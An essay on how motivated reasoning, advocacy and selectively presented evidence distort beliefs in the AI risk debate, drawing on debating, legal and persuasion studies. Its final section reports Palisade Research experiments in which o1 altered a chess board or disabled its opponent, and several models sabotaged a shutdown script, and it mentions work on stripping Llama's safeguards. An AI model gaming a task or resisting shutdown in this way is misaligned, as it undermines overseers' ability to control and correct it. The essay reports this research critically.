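People who warn about AI also attribute motives to those who disagree with them. In one chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with "strange alien purposes" wouldn't create a future full of flourishing people, because that isn't the most efficient way to fulfil those purposes. They write that they could end the chapter there, but that in their experience "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow".

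enfascination (2025), in *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, a LessWrong post, objected that this treats disagreement as emotional avoidance. The poster didn't mind the authors expecting some motivated disagreement, but thought they expected no other kind, and wanted them to admit that their own reasoning might be motivated as well. Cole Wyeth, who replied, said that no rule of good discussion forbids pointing out a possible bias. In his view the authors had accused no particular reader, had been unusually honest about what they expected, and had gone on to give more detailed arguments for anyone still unconvinced.

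Wyeth was right that the remark doesn't weaken the arguments that follow it. But it doesn't support them either, and it could distract from a better explanation of why people disagree. Another commenter offered such an explanation, which is that many sceptics don't accept that an AI trained on human writing would have alien purposes. That's a disagreement about what training does to a system, and a person could hold this view whether or not the authors' conclusion upset her. The commenter advised asking opponents for their objections instead of guessing at them.

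### How far could bias distort a belief?

These accusations would matter less if bias usually had a small effect. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd tried to estimate bias's total effect. He imagined a question on which an unbiased reading of the evidence would leave a person at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. Bias then multiplies those odds at eight points. Four are the person's own choices in framing the question and in selecting, evaluating and remembering evidence. The other four are the same choices made by people she trusts.

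For a typical thinker, Herd multiplied 1.25 (framing), 1.9 (selecting), 1.12 (evaluating) and 1.1 (remembering) by nearly identical numbers for the social stages, which gives about 9. Since the biases won't all push in the same direction, he kept only 70 percent of the excess over 1:

1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) ≈ 6.6

Odds of 6.6 to 1 are a probability of a little under 87 percent. He did the same for three other kinds of thinker.

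| Thinker | Total multiplier | After the adjustment | 50 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful about bias | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58 percent |
| Careful in selecting evidence | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69 percent |
| Typical | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86 percent |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 63.50 | 44.70 | 97 percent |

Most of this is guesswork, as Herd says repeatedly. Only the typical figures for selecting and evaluating evidence come fairly directly from reviews of experiments, and the figure for memory rests on weaker evidence. He calls the framing numbers a "pure wild guess", assumes that social influence roughly doubles everything, and guesses the 70 percent adjustment. Without the framing and social stages, the typical thinker goes from 50 percent to about 66 percent, so guesses account for more than half of the distortion in his estimate.

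Even the measured figures don't convert easily into odds. Herd treats choosing 1.9 times as many agreeable articles as multiplying the odds by 1.9. Suppose instead that each article is independent evidence that doubles or halves the odds. A person who reads four articles for her view and two against multiplies her odds by 4, while someone who reads twenty for and ten against multiplies them by 1,024. The true effect could be much smaller or larger than Herd's figure, depending on how much people read and how well they correct for their choice of articles.

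Herd's best illustration of framing comes from two well-known estimates of AI risk. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent. Soares listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the chance of doom above 90 percent. Herd found that accepting either framing would pull his own estimate strongly towards that author's conclusion. A person could adopt either framing without wanting its conclusion to be true. The effect of framing is therefore a reason for everyone in the debate to be less confident, but not a reason to discount one side more than the other.

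### Testimony and arguments

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but chemists accept the ring structure because of experiments, and the results of those experiments don't depend on how Kekulé got the idea.

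The origin of a belief matters when the belief itself is the evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an executive at the company tells him she has seen confidential results showing that it is. If she would say this 90 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, her word multiplies his odds by 9, and he should raise his estimate to about 69 percent. Now suppose she stands to gain from alarm and would say it 60 percent of the time when it was false, instead of 10 percent. Her word then multiplies his odds by only 1.5, and he should raise his estimate to about 27 percent.

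If she would give the warning whether or not it was true, like the clever arguer with the boxes, he should stay at 20. Her motive gives him no reason to go lower, because she isn't more likely to give the warning when it is false. Someone who becomes less worried about AI because AI companies warn about it is making a mistake, unless he had been relying on their word before. The same goes for someone who becomes more worried because a company says the product it sells is safe.

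If the executive publishes the experiment and other people get the same result, readers no longer need to trust her. Readers can check only part of most arguments about AI risk. A reader can follow the logic of Carlsmith's six steps herself, but she has to rely partly on his judgment for the probabilities. A speaker's motive is a reason for her to give less weight to whatever she takes on trust, including that the speaker has left out nothing important, but it doesn't weaken the parts she can check.

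Motives can make people better at finding mistakes. In an experiment that Herd describes, Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked participants which cards they would turn over to test a rule. About 15 percent ordinarily chose the cards that could disprove it, but about 50 percent did so when the rule suggested that they might die early. This is a reason to show an argument to someone who badly wants it to be wrong. Andreessen's dislike of regulation may make him a poor judge of the overall risk, but it also gives him a reason to look hard for flaws in the case that AI is dangerous.

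### Why opponents look biased

Even when a motive would matter, it's hard to tell whether it has affected anyone's thinking. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from some standard, such as the truth. On this account, judgments about who is biased depend on judgments about what is true. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent will think that people who repeatedly say 0.1 percent are making errors in the same direction, which looks like bias, and they will think the same of her. Both sides can get this impression without reasoning badly, so the impression alone gives neither an independent reason to dismiss the other.

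Debunking a belief means arguing against it by pointing to what caused it instead of to evidence that it is false. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks when a person can reasonably keep a belief by attributing bias to those who reject it. He thinks this is harder than people suppose, partly because they notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. If Alice discounts Bob's opinion because he works for an AI company, she needs some reason to think that her own reasoning is less biased than his, and feeling objective isn't such a reason because Bob feels objective too.

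The political scientist Andrew Little formulated the difficulty mathematically in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). As Herd summarises the result, suppose an observer has only a rough indication of someone's motives, such as party membership, and doesn't know their prior beliefs. Then for any motivated reasoner there is a possible person with no motive, but with different prior beliefs, who would end up with exactly the same beliefs.

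For example, Ravi starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent, that AI will cause a catastrophe. He reads a report that should multiply his odds by 3, making them 1 to 3. But he belongs to a group that admires people who face up to doom, and his wish for its admiration multiplies his odds by another 3, so he ends at 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Sofia has no such motive, but she starts at 1 to 3 because she has long thought that people handle powerful technologies badly. The same report takes her to 1 to 1 as well. They would end at equal odds whatever factor f the report deserved, because (1/9) × f × 3 = (1/3) × f.

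An observer who sees only their conclusions can't tell which of them is motivated. Asking Ravi what he thought beforehand may not help, because the motive could have affected that opinion too. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning motives at random, as in the Team Spain and Team Greece study. But nobody can randomly assign people to careers in AI safety or venture capital, so evidence about motives in this debate will usually be weaker.

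Sofia might still be wrong, and even unreasonable, if she had formed her view of technology carelessly. But an accusation of motivated reasoning would be false and would not address her actual mistake.

### When an accusation of motive carries weight

A person's motive can count against their argument when the audience has to rely on their judgment, such as when an executive describes results that nobody else has seen. The accuser then has to show that the person's motives, on balance, favour the particular claim. Pointing out that someone works in AI doesn't show this, because an AI company can gain from making its product sound powerful and lose from making it sound deadly.

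The accuser also needs evidence that the motive influenced the argument. He could compare people who have the motive with similar people who don't, or check whether someone's opinion changed when her interests did. A record of errors that all favoured her interests would be stronger evidence. The 2019 accusation against Krueger included no such evidence. The accuser should also apply the same test to himself and his allies. Sacks invested in technology before he went to the White House, and that counts against his charge about as much as Anthropic's plans to sell shares count against its warnings.

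Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is safe, based on tests it won't release. It has made three such announcements before, and each time independent testers found serious problems it had missed. A listener can reasonably object that the company has a motive for thinking its models are safe. Her objection is strong, and she should give the fourth announcement little weight. The same objection would be strong against a campaign group that raises money by publishing frightening estimates without explaining its methods, if outside reviewers had found three earlier estimates much too high.

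## Does arguing for a conclusion change what the arguer believes?

The commenter who accused Krueger took his outreach as a sign of a bias he already had, but outreach might also produce a bias. A researcher could start with an open mind, decide that AI risk deserves a talk, and end a week of preparation more convinced than the evidence warrants because she spent the week making the case. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when arguing for a position changes the speaker's own belief. If this is common, Krueger's defender was wrong to treat outreach and motivated cognition as nearly unrelated.

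Experimenters test whether arguing for a conclusion changes belief by assigning people to sides at random, as they did with the teams in the Spain and Greece study. Comparing campaigners with everybody else wouldn't show this, because people mostly campaign for what they already believe. With random assignment, if the two sides' beliefs differ after they prepare their arguments, the preparation probably caused the difference.

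### Debaters who don't choose their side

The most realistic test took place at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. Organisers announce a motion, randomly assign debaters to propose or oppose it, and give them fifteen minutes to prepare without looking anything up. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, including one on funding geoengineering instead of trying to limit climate change.

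The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate, and after the hour-long debate. They estimated how likely it was that checkable statements that would help one side if true were in fact true. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the debates in the other rooms, which measures confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. They could win money for accurate estimates of both kinds. They also divided a few euros between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

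At the start of the tournament, both sides had the same beliefs about the facts. After fifteen minutes of preparation, they were about 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that helped it. They were also about 6 points apart on who would win in the other rooms, but their donations barely differed. The competition's judges, who had no side to argue, gave answers between the two, and the researchers concluded that both sides had moved about equally. A typical debater therefore moved 3 or 4 points, about half the gap between the sides.

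On the two belief measures, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory effects may be larger because researchers pick especially divisive topics and journals prefer to publish large effects. In their own study, the gap in factual beliefs also varied greatly by topic. It was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero for several other motions.

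Hearing the other side for an hour didn't remove the effect. Afterwards, debaters could list more arguments for their opponents' position than before, but the gap on the facts was still about 5 points and the gap in confidence was about 8. Neither gap had changed by a statistically reliable amount. When the researchers asked about the facts again the next day, at the end of the online tournaments, most of that gap remained.

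Among debaters with more than the median years of debating experience, the gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large as among the others, but the gap in confidence was just as large. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 euros to 50 made no clear difference.

The debates did reduce disagreement along political lines. Before speaking, left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points on the facts, in the direction that suited their politics. Afterwards they differed by 1.4 points. Many of them had just argued against their own political leanings. This suggests that hearing opposing arguments can change people's minds, but less so when their task is to defeat those arguments.

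### Lawyers and law students

*The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people, in which an incentive to advocate for someone was enough to change participants' beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. This happened even when the experimenters paid them to form true beliefs, and even when they were professional lawyers. A debater might let her beliefs drift because nothing depends on them, but a lawyer who overrates her case will give her client bad advice. Lawyers are also taught that they can argue for a client while keeping an unbiased view.

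Melnikoff and Strohminger call the bias automatic, meaning that people can't prevent it by deciding to, but an automatic bias can still be small.

Spamann (2020) found something similar in a classroom exercise in which law students predicted how legal arguments would fare. Within 40 minutes of receiving a side to represent, the students leaned towards it, and reminding them that prediction calls for more neutrality than advocacy didn't help. He also explains that records of practising lawyers' predictions can't show whether arguing for a side changes belief, because lawyers partly choose their sides. An optimistic lawyer may have taken the case because she already thought it was strong. The same problem arises with anyone who chose to warn about AI.

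### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues tested whether the point at which people learn their side matters. Autor describes the design in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Both members of each pair of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver of a car. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had thirty minutes to agree on a payment. Delay cost them both legal fees. If they never agreed, they paid heavier fees and the motorcyclist received $30,560, the amount a real judge had awarded.

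Before bargaining, each participant guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. Others learned their roles just before they bargained, after they had read the testimony and given both answers.

Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the award and about fairness, by roughly one standard deviation each, and settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing the roles early again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was substantially smaller. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the effects on the two judgments were also smaller, at 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations.

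The difference in guesses can't show whether people who guessed before learning their role changed their beliefs later, because they had no side to favour yet. The bargaining is better evidence, because by then everyone had a side. Pairs who had read the testimony before learning their roles still found it easier to agree, which suggests that they kept at least some of their neutral view over the next half-hour. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the design is that it's easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made. These participants had also recorded their estimates, which may have helped them stick to them.

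Little and Nunnari, as mentioned earlier, found a similar effect of order with political information.

This is better news for someone like Ines, who looked into the question before she began giving talks, than for Graham, who did nearly all his reading as a campaigner. But it protects Ines only when she judges evidence she read before the talks began. She will read any new paper as someone with a talk to give, much as the bargainers who knew their roles read the testimony. Anyone who campaigns about AI for ten years will read most of the relevant research after taking a side, because most of it didn't exist when they started.

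Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff later tried to help people who already had a side. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), they gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students, all of whom knew their roles before reading it. They told about half the pairs that people in disputes often overlook weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student in those pairs to list some. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The two parties' guesses about the judge's award differed by an average of about $4,700 in these pairs and about $21,800 in the others.

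The study had only 49 pairs, and those percentages come from one failure in 23 and nine in 26, so the true benefit could be much smaller. The instructions also told students that the judge's ruling is often worse for their side than they expect, and some may have adjusted their guesses in response. But just telling people about the bias had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. People who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they were immune. So an activist's report that campaigning hasn't biased her judgment is only weak evidence.

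### Why arguing changes beliefs

One explanation is that people look for evidence that will help them argue, then forget that they went looking for it. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, gave people a persuasive task and found that they gathered information selectively, in a way that suited what they had to argue.

The debaters couldn't look anything up, so they prepared from memory, and on average they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance explained 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs and 44 percent of the effect on confidence. These estimates depend on assumptions about what else influenced the debaters, since nobody randomised how many arguments they thought of. The imbalance could affect their beliefs and confidence only because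 they failed to correct for it.

People can also weigh the same evidence differently. Both parties to the lawsuit had the same 27 pages, so finding different documents can't explain their disagreement. In their review of these experiments, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to selective evaluation of the information. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) describes an experiment in which Simon and colleagues gave people roles in a case but told them the judge had already decided it, which removed most of the reason to persuade anyone. The participants' own verdicts still leaned towards their assigned side, and their view of the evidence shifted to match.

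More information can increase bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that giving negotiators in a simulated wage dispute more background information made their ideas of a fair outcome more biased, presumably because they had more to interpret in their own favour. The AI debate has a lot of background information, from old forecasts to analogies with evolution, and people can read much of it in more than one way. Thompson and Loewenstein also found that the bias was milder after bargaining. An hour with the other side may have helped more in the negotiation study than in the debate study because negotiators have to reach an agreement, whereas debaters have to win.

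A third explanation is that sincere people are more persuasive. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so that they won't show the nervousness that comes from saying something they don't believe. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, von Hippel advises people whose success depends on persuasion to convince themselves first.

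Some experiments have found that people become more confident in a claim when they expect to persuade others of it. In a study of 600 online workers, Soldà and colleagues (2020) found that participants overestimated their test scores by more when they expected to have to convince others that they had done well. The difference averaged only about two-thirds of a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 31, but the added confidence did make people more persuasive. In an earlier study of 688 participants by two of the researchers who studied debaters, expecting to persuade others raised people's stated chance of having done well by 6 percentage points. Listeners had to judge these claims about the speaker's own ability partly from her manner, and sincerity may help less when an audience can check the argument itself. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side did score slightly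 higher, but the evidence was borderline.

Being more persuasive might be a side effect of self-persuasion rather than the reason for it. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, thinks people produce one-sided arguments because reasoning developed for persuading others, and they convince themselves as a by-product. He also doubts that overconfidence helps in the long run, since it may backfire. On either account, someone preparing a talk about AI may believe her case more after building it.

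Finally, people may want their beliefs to match what they have told others. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people had to convince others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points higher than an unpaid comparison group did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to say something false, while people paid only $1 felt less uncomfortable if they decided they had meant it.

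Wanting to be consistent with past statements can't fully explain the shift, because the debaters' beliefs had changed before they spoke to an audience, and the gap didn't reliably grow afterward. But a debating tournament is a poor place to look for this effect, because everyone knows the speakers didn't choose their sides, and nobody will accuse a debater of inconsistency for later arguing the opposite. A scientist who has told a parliamentary committee that AI could kill everyone, or that the idea is nonsense, will find it more embarrassing to change her mind.

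The timing also matters for Krueger's post, because the debaters' beliefs shifted while they were working out how to make their case, which is the part of outreach he asked for help with. His critic was right to see a danger there. But the debaters moved only a few points, which is too little to diagnose motivated reasoning in any particular person. Someone who plans her argument and also asks what is wrong with it is doing something closer to the exercise that helped the business students.

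### From assigned sides to chosen ones

Krueger wasn't assigned his side, so it is hard to say how far these results apply to him. An advocate who chose her position may shift her beliefs less by arguing for it, because she already knows the arguments and finds them convincing. She may also have more reason to protect it, since her friendships and reputation can depend on it, as an assigned debater's do not. We can't tell from the experiments which of these matters more. They do show that merely having a side to argue can bias people, which is some reason to expect the same of people who chose theirs, whether they campaign about AI risk or write monthly columns calling it hype.

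Duration is a bigger uncertainty. The debating study followed people only until the next day, and most debaters argued for several unrelated positions during that time. An AI risk advocate may make the same case for a decade. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent, and preparing a talk affects her as much as it would affect a debater who moved from 50 percent to 53.6. The debater's odds grow by a factor of

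(0.536 / 0.464) / (0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 1.155.

The same factor would raise the researcher's probability from 20 percent to a little over 22 percent. If she gave thirty talks, each with the same effect, and none of the effect wore off, her odds would grow by a factor of about 75, which would bring her probability to about 95 percent.

That much growth is unlikely. Part of the debaters' shift came from thinking up new arguments for their side, and by her tenth talk she would mostly be repeating herself. Her audiences would also raise some good objections. These are reasons to expect the effect to level off, but no experiment shows where. A bias that stops at 22 percent hardly matters next to the other uncertainties about AI, whereas one that reaches 50 percent would make experienced advocates poor judges of the risk.

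### A study that would measure the effect

Researchers could randomly assign when people start arguing publicly about AI risk, even though they can't randomly assign what those people believe. They could recruit people who want to give talks, some to warn about AI risk and some to argue that the warnings are exaggerated. Everyone would get the same reading material. A lottery would then pick half of each camp to start preparing and giving talks immediately, while the rest waited a year. A training programme with more applicants than places could run this study without turning away anyone it would otherwise have accepted.

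The researchers would ask everyone to estimate the risk at the start and again after one month, six months and a year. Because nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk, they would also pay for accurate forecasts of events within that year, such as whether AI systems will pass a particular safety test. To measure bias in how people weigh evidence, they could show people summaries of invented studies with identical methods, randomly varying whether the results were alarming or reassuring, and explain afterwards that the studies were fictional. If giving talks makes people less fair, speakers should start to judge the methods more harshly when the results hurt their case.

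Speakers might also change their minds because they learned something, and comparing worried speakers with doubting ones would help to distinguish this from self-persuasion. Self-persuasion would be the likelier explanation if worried speakers became more worried than worried people still waiting to speak, while doubting speakers became less worried than doubters still waiting. If both groups of speakers moved towards the same answer, they probably learned something from preparing or from their audiences.

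To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect the size of the debaters', about a quarter of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 16 / 0.25² = 256 people in each group, or about 1,000 altogether if they want a separate answer for each camp. It might be hard to find 500 doubters who want to give talks. The researchers would also have to keep surveying speakers who quit, because those who come to doubt their own case will probably stop giving talks.

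## What can an audience learn from evidence chosen to persuade it?

A speaker with sound judgment can still mislead an audience with true statements, because she has to choose which ones to make. Selected evidence is evidence that a speaker presents because it favours a conclusion, while leaving out the rest. Most talks about AI risk contain some, and so do most columns that call the risk hype. Listeners who forget about the selection will be too easily convinced, but if they ignore all selected evidence, they will learn nothing from anyone who argues about the subject.

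### Ten tests and one slide

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, returned to the clever arguer who works for the owner of box B, this time supposing that the arguer may say only true things but needn't say everything he knows. If the listener simply updates on each true statement, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe whatever he likes.

Yudkowsky's solution is to ask what rule the speaker followed in choosing what to say. In his example, a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and the listener initially thinks that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. A speaker flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is 2 to 1 evidence that the coin favours heads, and each tail is equally strong evidence that it favours tails. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three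 flips, whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 and the listener should be about 89 percent sure that the coin favours heads. If his rule was to report every head, the same report implies that the other seven flips were tails, and she should be only about 6 percent sure.

The same thing happens with evidence about AI. Suppose an advocate runs ten independent tests on a new model. Each test raises an alarm with probability 0.5 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. His listener first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous (odds of 1 to 9). He then shows her a slide with one alarming result.

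If she treats the result as a random draw, she multiplies her odds by 0.5/0.2:

(1/9) × 2.5 ≈ 0.278, or about 22 percent.

Now suppose she knows that he ran ten tests and always shows one alarming result if he has one. She has learned only that at least one test raised an alarm. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999 if the model is dangerous and 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.893 if it isn't, so her odds hardly move:

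(1/9) × (0.999 / 0.893) ≈ 0.124, or about 11 percent.

If he showed her all ten results, each alarm would multiply her odds by 2.5 and each reassuring result would multiply them by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

| What the listener learns | Her estimate that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| One alarming result, which she takes as a random draw | 22 percent |
| One alarming result, which she knows he picked from ten | 11 percent |
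| All ten results, with five alarms | 51 percent |
| All ten results, with two alarms | under 2 percent |

The advocate could have shown the same slide in either of the last two cases. With two alarms, he has made the model look more dangerous than his own evidence suggests. With five, he has understated his case, because a listener who allows for the selection gives the slide almost no weight.

A listener learns even less when a company picks one reassuring result from ten tests to publicize. If the result were chosen at random, it would lower her estimate that the model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent. Once she knows that the company picked it, her estimate should stay at 10 percent, because almost any model, dangerous or safe, would pass at least one test.

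Selected evidence can still be informative if a speaker with a bad case probably couldn't have found it. A safe model would raise five or more alarms only about 3 percent of the time, so an advocate who can show five has told his listener a lot, however eager he was to find them. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) makes this point about arguments in general. It's usually harder to argue convincingly for something false, so the quality of a clever arguer's case can be evidence even though his choice of conclusion isn't.

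In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's estimate should rise with each point a clever arguer makes, because there may be more to come, and drop sharply when he stops. Suppose the advocate reads out all his alarming results, one at a time. After the third, the listener knows that at least three tests were alarming, and her estimate should be about 25 percent. If he then stops, she knows that the other seven were reassuring, and her estimate should fall to about 6 percent.

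*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. A reader who is annoyed by an argument usually already knows the dispute and the best points on her own side. She has no reason to think the speaker left out points in her favour that she doesn't already know, so a fact he cites should count against her view as much as it would from anyone else. People hearing about the subject for the first time, and from only one side, have the most reason to be suspicious, and they are the people outreach is meant for.

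### When suspicion forces speakers to tell everything

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied when an audience can learn the whole truth from someone who would rather hide some of it. In their 1986 paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, they model a speaker who can withhold facts but can't fake them. If the listener knows what the speaker has information about and what he wants her to believe, she can assume that anything he withholds is bad for his case.

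The advocate with ten tests can't do better than full disclosure with such a listener, so she learns what he found, however many tests raised alarms. If five did and he shows only four, she assumes the other six were reassuring, and her estimate ends at about 21 percent instead of 51. He therefore shows the fifth. If only two raised alarms, he still shows both, because showing one would leave her estimate at 0.4 percent instead of 1.6.

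This reasoning also explains how evidence for a claim can make a listener doubt it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on Gwern.net, treats arguments as data points that someone has filtered before sharing. If a listener hears a weak argument from someone who would have given a better one if he had it, she can reasonably become less convinced.

However, audiences for AI risk rarely know enough to reason this way. They don't know whether a speaker ran ten tests or one, or whether he left something out because it hurt his case or because he had only forty minutes. A listener who assumes the worst about a speaker who was short of time could end up 0.4 percent confident in his claim when the full results would have made her 51 percent confident. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers doesn't generally make up for this lack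 of knowledge, but that it can if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

Courts rely on opposing advocates to bring out the evidence. Yudkowsky thought that two clever arguers, one for each side, are almost as good as one curious inquirer, but that real questions often have more than two sides. For example, a company selling an AI model and a campaigner who fears it both have some reason to make the model sound powerful, so a debate between them might never bring up evidence that it is mediocre. It would take a third speaker, who thinks AI is overrated, to mention that evidence.

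### Designing the test to persuade

An advocate can influence an audience even if he reports every result, because he can choose which test to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and she will do so if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can design the investigation, but he has to report its findings honestly, and the judge knows the design.

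An investigation that always revealed the truth would get him a conviction 30 percent of the time. Instead he designs one that always incriminates a guilty defendant and also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. It produces an incriminating result with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7) = 0.6.

Half of those results come from guilty defendants, so each one raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50 percent, and she convicts. The prosecutor has doubled his conviction rate without hiding anything or fooling the judge. Her average belief stays at 30 percent, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. He gains because her decision depends only on whether her belief reaches 50 percent, and his design gets it there as often as possible.

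An AI risk advocate could do the same with a legislator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous and will support a new rule if her estimate reaches 50 percent. The advocate needs a test that raises an alarm for every dangerous model and for one in nine safe ones. The alarm then sounds 20 percent of the time and wins the legislator's support each time, whereas a perfect test would win it only 10 percent of the time. A company that opposes the rule would do best to run no test, because the legislator already doesn't support the rule.

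In both examples the listener knows how often the test gives false alarms, but real audiences often don't, and neither do some of the people who run the tests. So anyone who hears that an AI model did something frightening in an experiment should ask what a harmless model would have done in the same experiment.

### Who bothers to argue

Selection also happens before anyone writes a talk, because people on one side may care more about arguing. A writer who doubts that AI is an existential risk calls this the motivation gap. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has an obvious reason to spend years explaining why, while someone who finds the argument unconvincing mostly works on something else. The writer compares this to religion, where missionaries go door to door and atheists don't, but a householder can infer very little from this about whether God exists.

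A student who looks into AI risk may find polished videos and full-time researchers arguing that the risk is real, and angry posts arguing that it isn't. By the writer's account, the AI safety field had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff, while almost no organisation was dedicated to doubting the risk. The doubters who did write often had other motives, such as political hostility or the fun of mockery, which weakened their arguments. The student could easily conclude that there were no good arguments for doubt, when the people who might have made them were working on other things.

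The effect could be large even if neither side were angrier or lazier than the other. Suppose believers write a hundred essays and doubters write five, and essay quality follows the same bell curve on both sides. On average, the best of the hundred will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical essay, and the best of the five only about 1.2. A careful reader who compares the best essay from each side will then usually favour the believers, even though the two sides have equally good cases.

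The writer doesn't claim that the less motivated side is right. People who warned about damage to the ozone layer cared more than those who didn't, and they were correct. The side giving the warning isn't always the more motivated one either, since fossil fuel companies have paid for many efforts to cast doubt on climate change. The writer expected AI companies to do something similar once regulation threatened their profits.

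One reader objected that good work on either side comes from people who care about the truth, and that people lost money and reputation doing much of the early work on AI risk. That may well be true, but even people who care about the truth have to decide which questions deserve their time. The writer suggests correcting for this by imagining how strong the neglected side's case would be if it also had a hundred full-time advocates. Nobody can do that precisely, but it is a good reason not to treat a lack of strong counterarguments as strong evidence, particularly when nobody has been paid to look for them.

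### Palisade Research

Palisade Research is a nonprofit that runs experiments on AI systems and uses the results to explain the risks to the public and policymakers. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, describes two of its main findings. In one experiment, researchers had OpenAI's o1 model play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and o1 tried to win by altering the board position or disabling its opponent. In the other, some models disabled a script that would have shut them down during a task, even after researchers told them to allow the shutdown.

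The results depend heavily on the wording of those instructions. When the researchers told models to allow themselves to be shut down, every Claude, Gemini and Grok model complied, while OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100 and its codex-mini in 12. Without that instruction, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100, codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

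One critic said that Palisade thinks of an experiment, keeps changing it until it looks scary, then publishes it. The critic conceded that this description wasn't accurate in every respect, and that an organisation could work this way without overstating anything it published. The advocate's slide has the same problem, because it was accurate but chosen to persuade.

A member of Palisade's staff called the description "close, but importantly different". The staff member said that Palisade publishes whatever is interesting or surprising, and that it would have published a follow-up study by others that made an earlier, alarming result about AI deception look much less clear. The staff member also acknowledged that choosing what to investigate matters at least as much as choosing what to publish. Palisade looks for behaviour that current models can show, that bears on a step in its argument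 about AI risk, and that will make an honest impression on non-experts.

The critic then went through Palisade's publications from before 2025, which included ways to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama models and a browser extension that showed how AI could manipulate readers. Most had little to do with Palisade's main concern, AI agents escaping human control, but nearly all were scary. The staff member, who had joined in November 2024, agreed with that description. As they understood it, Palisade had begun with "scary demos" and tests of hacking ability, and had since moved towards experiments that bear on its actual argument, though it still did some of the older work.

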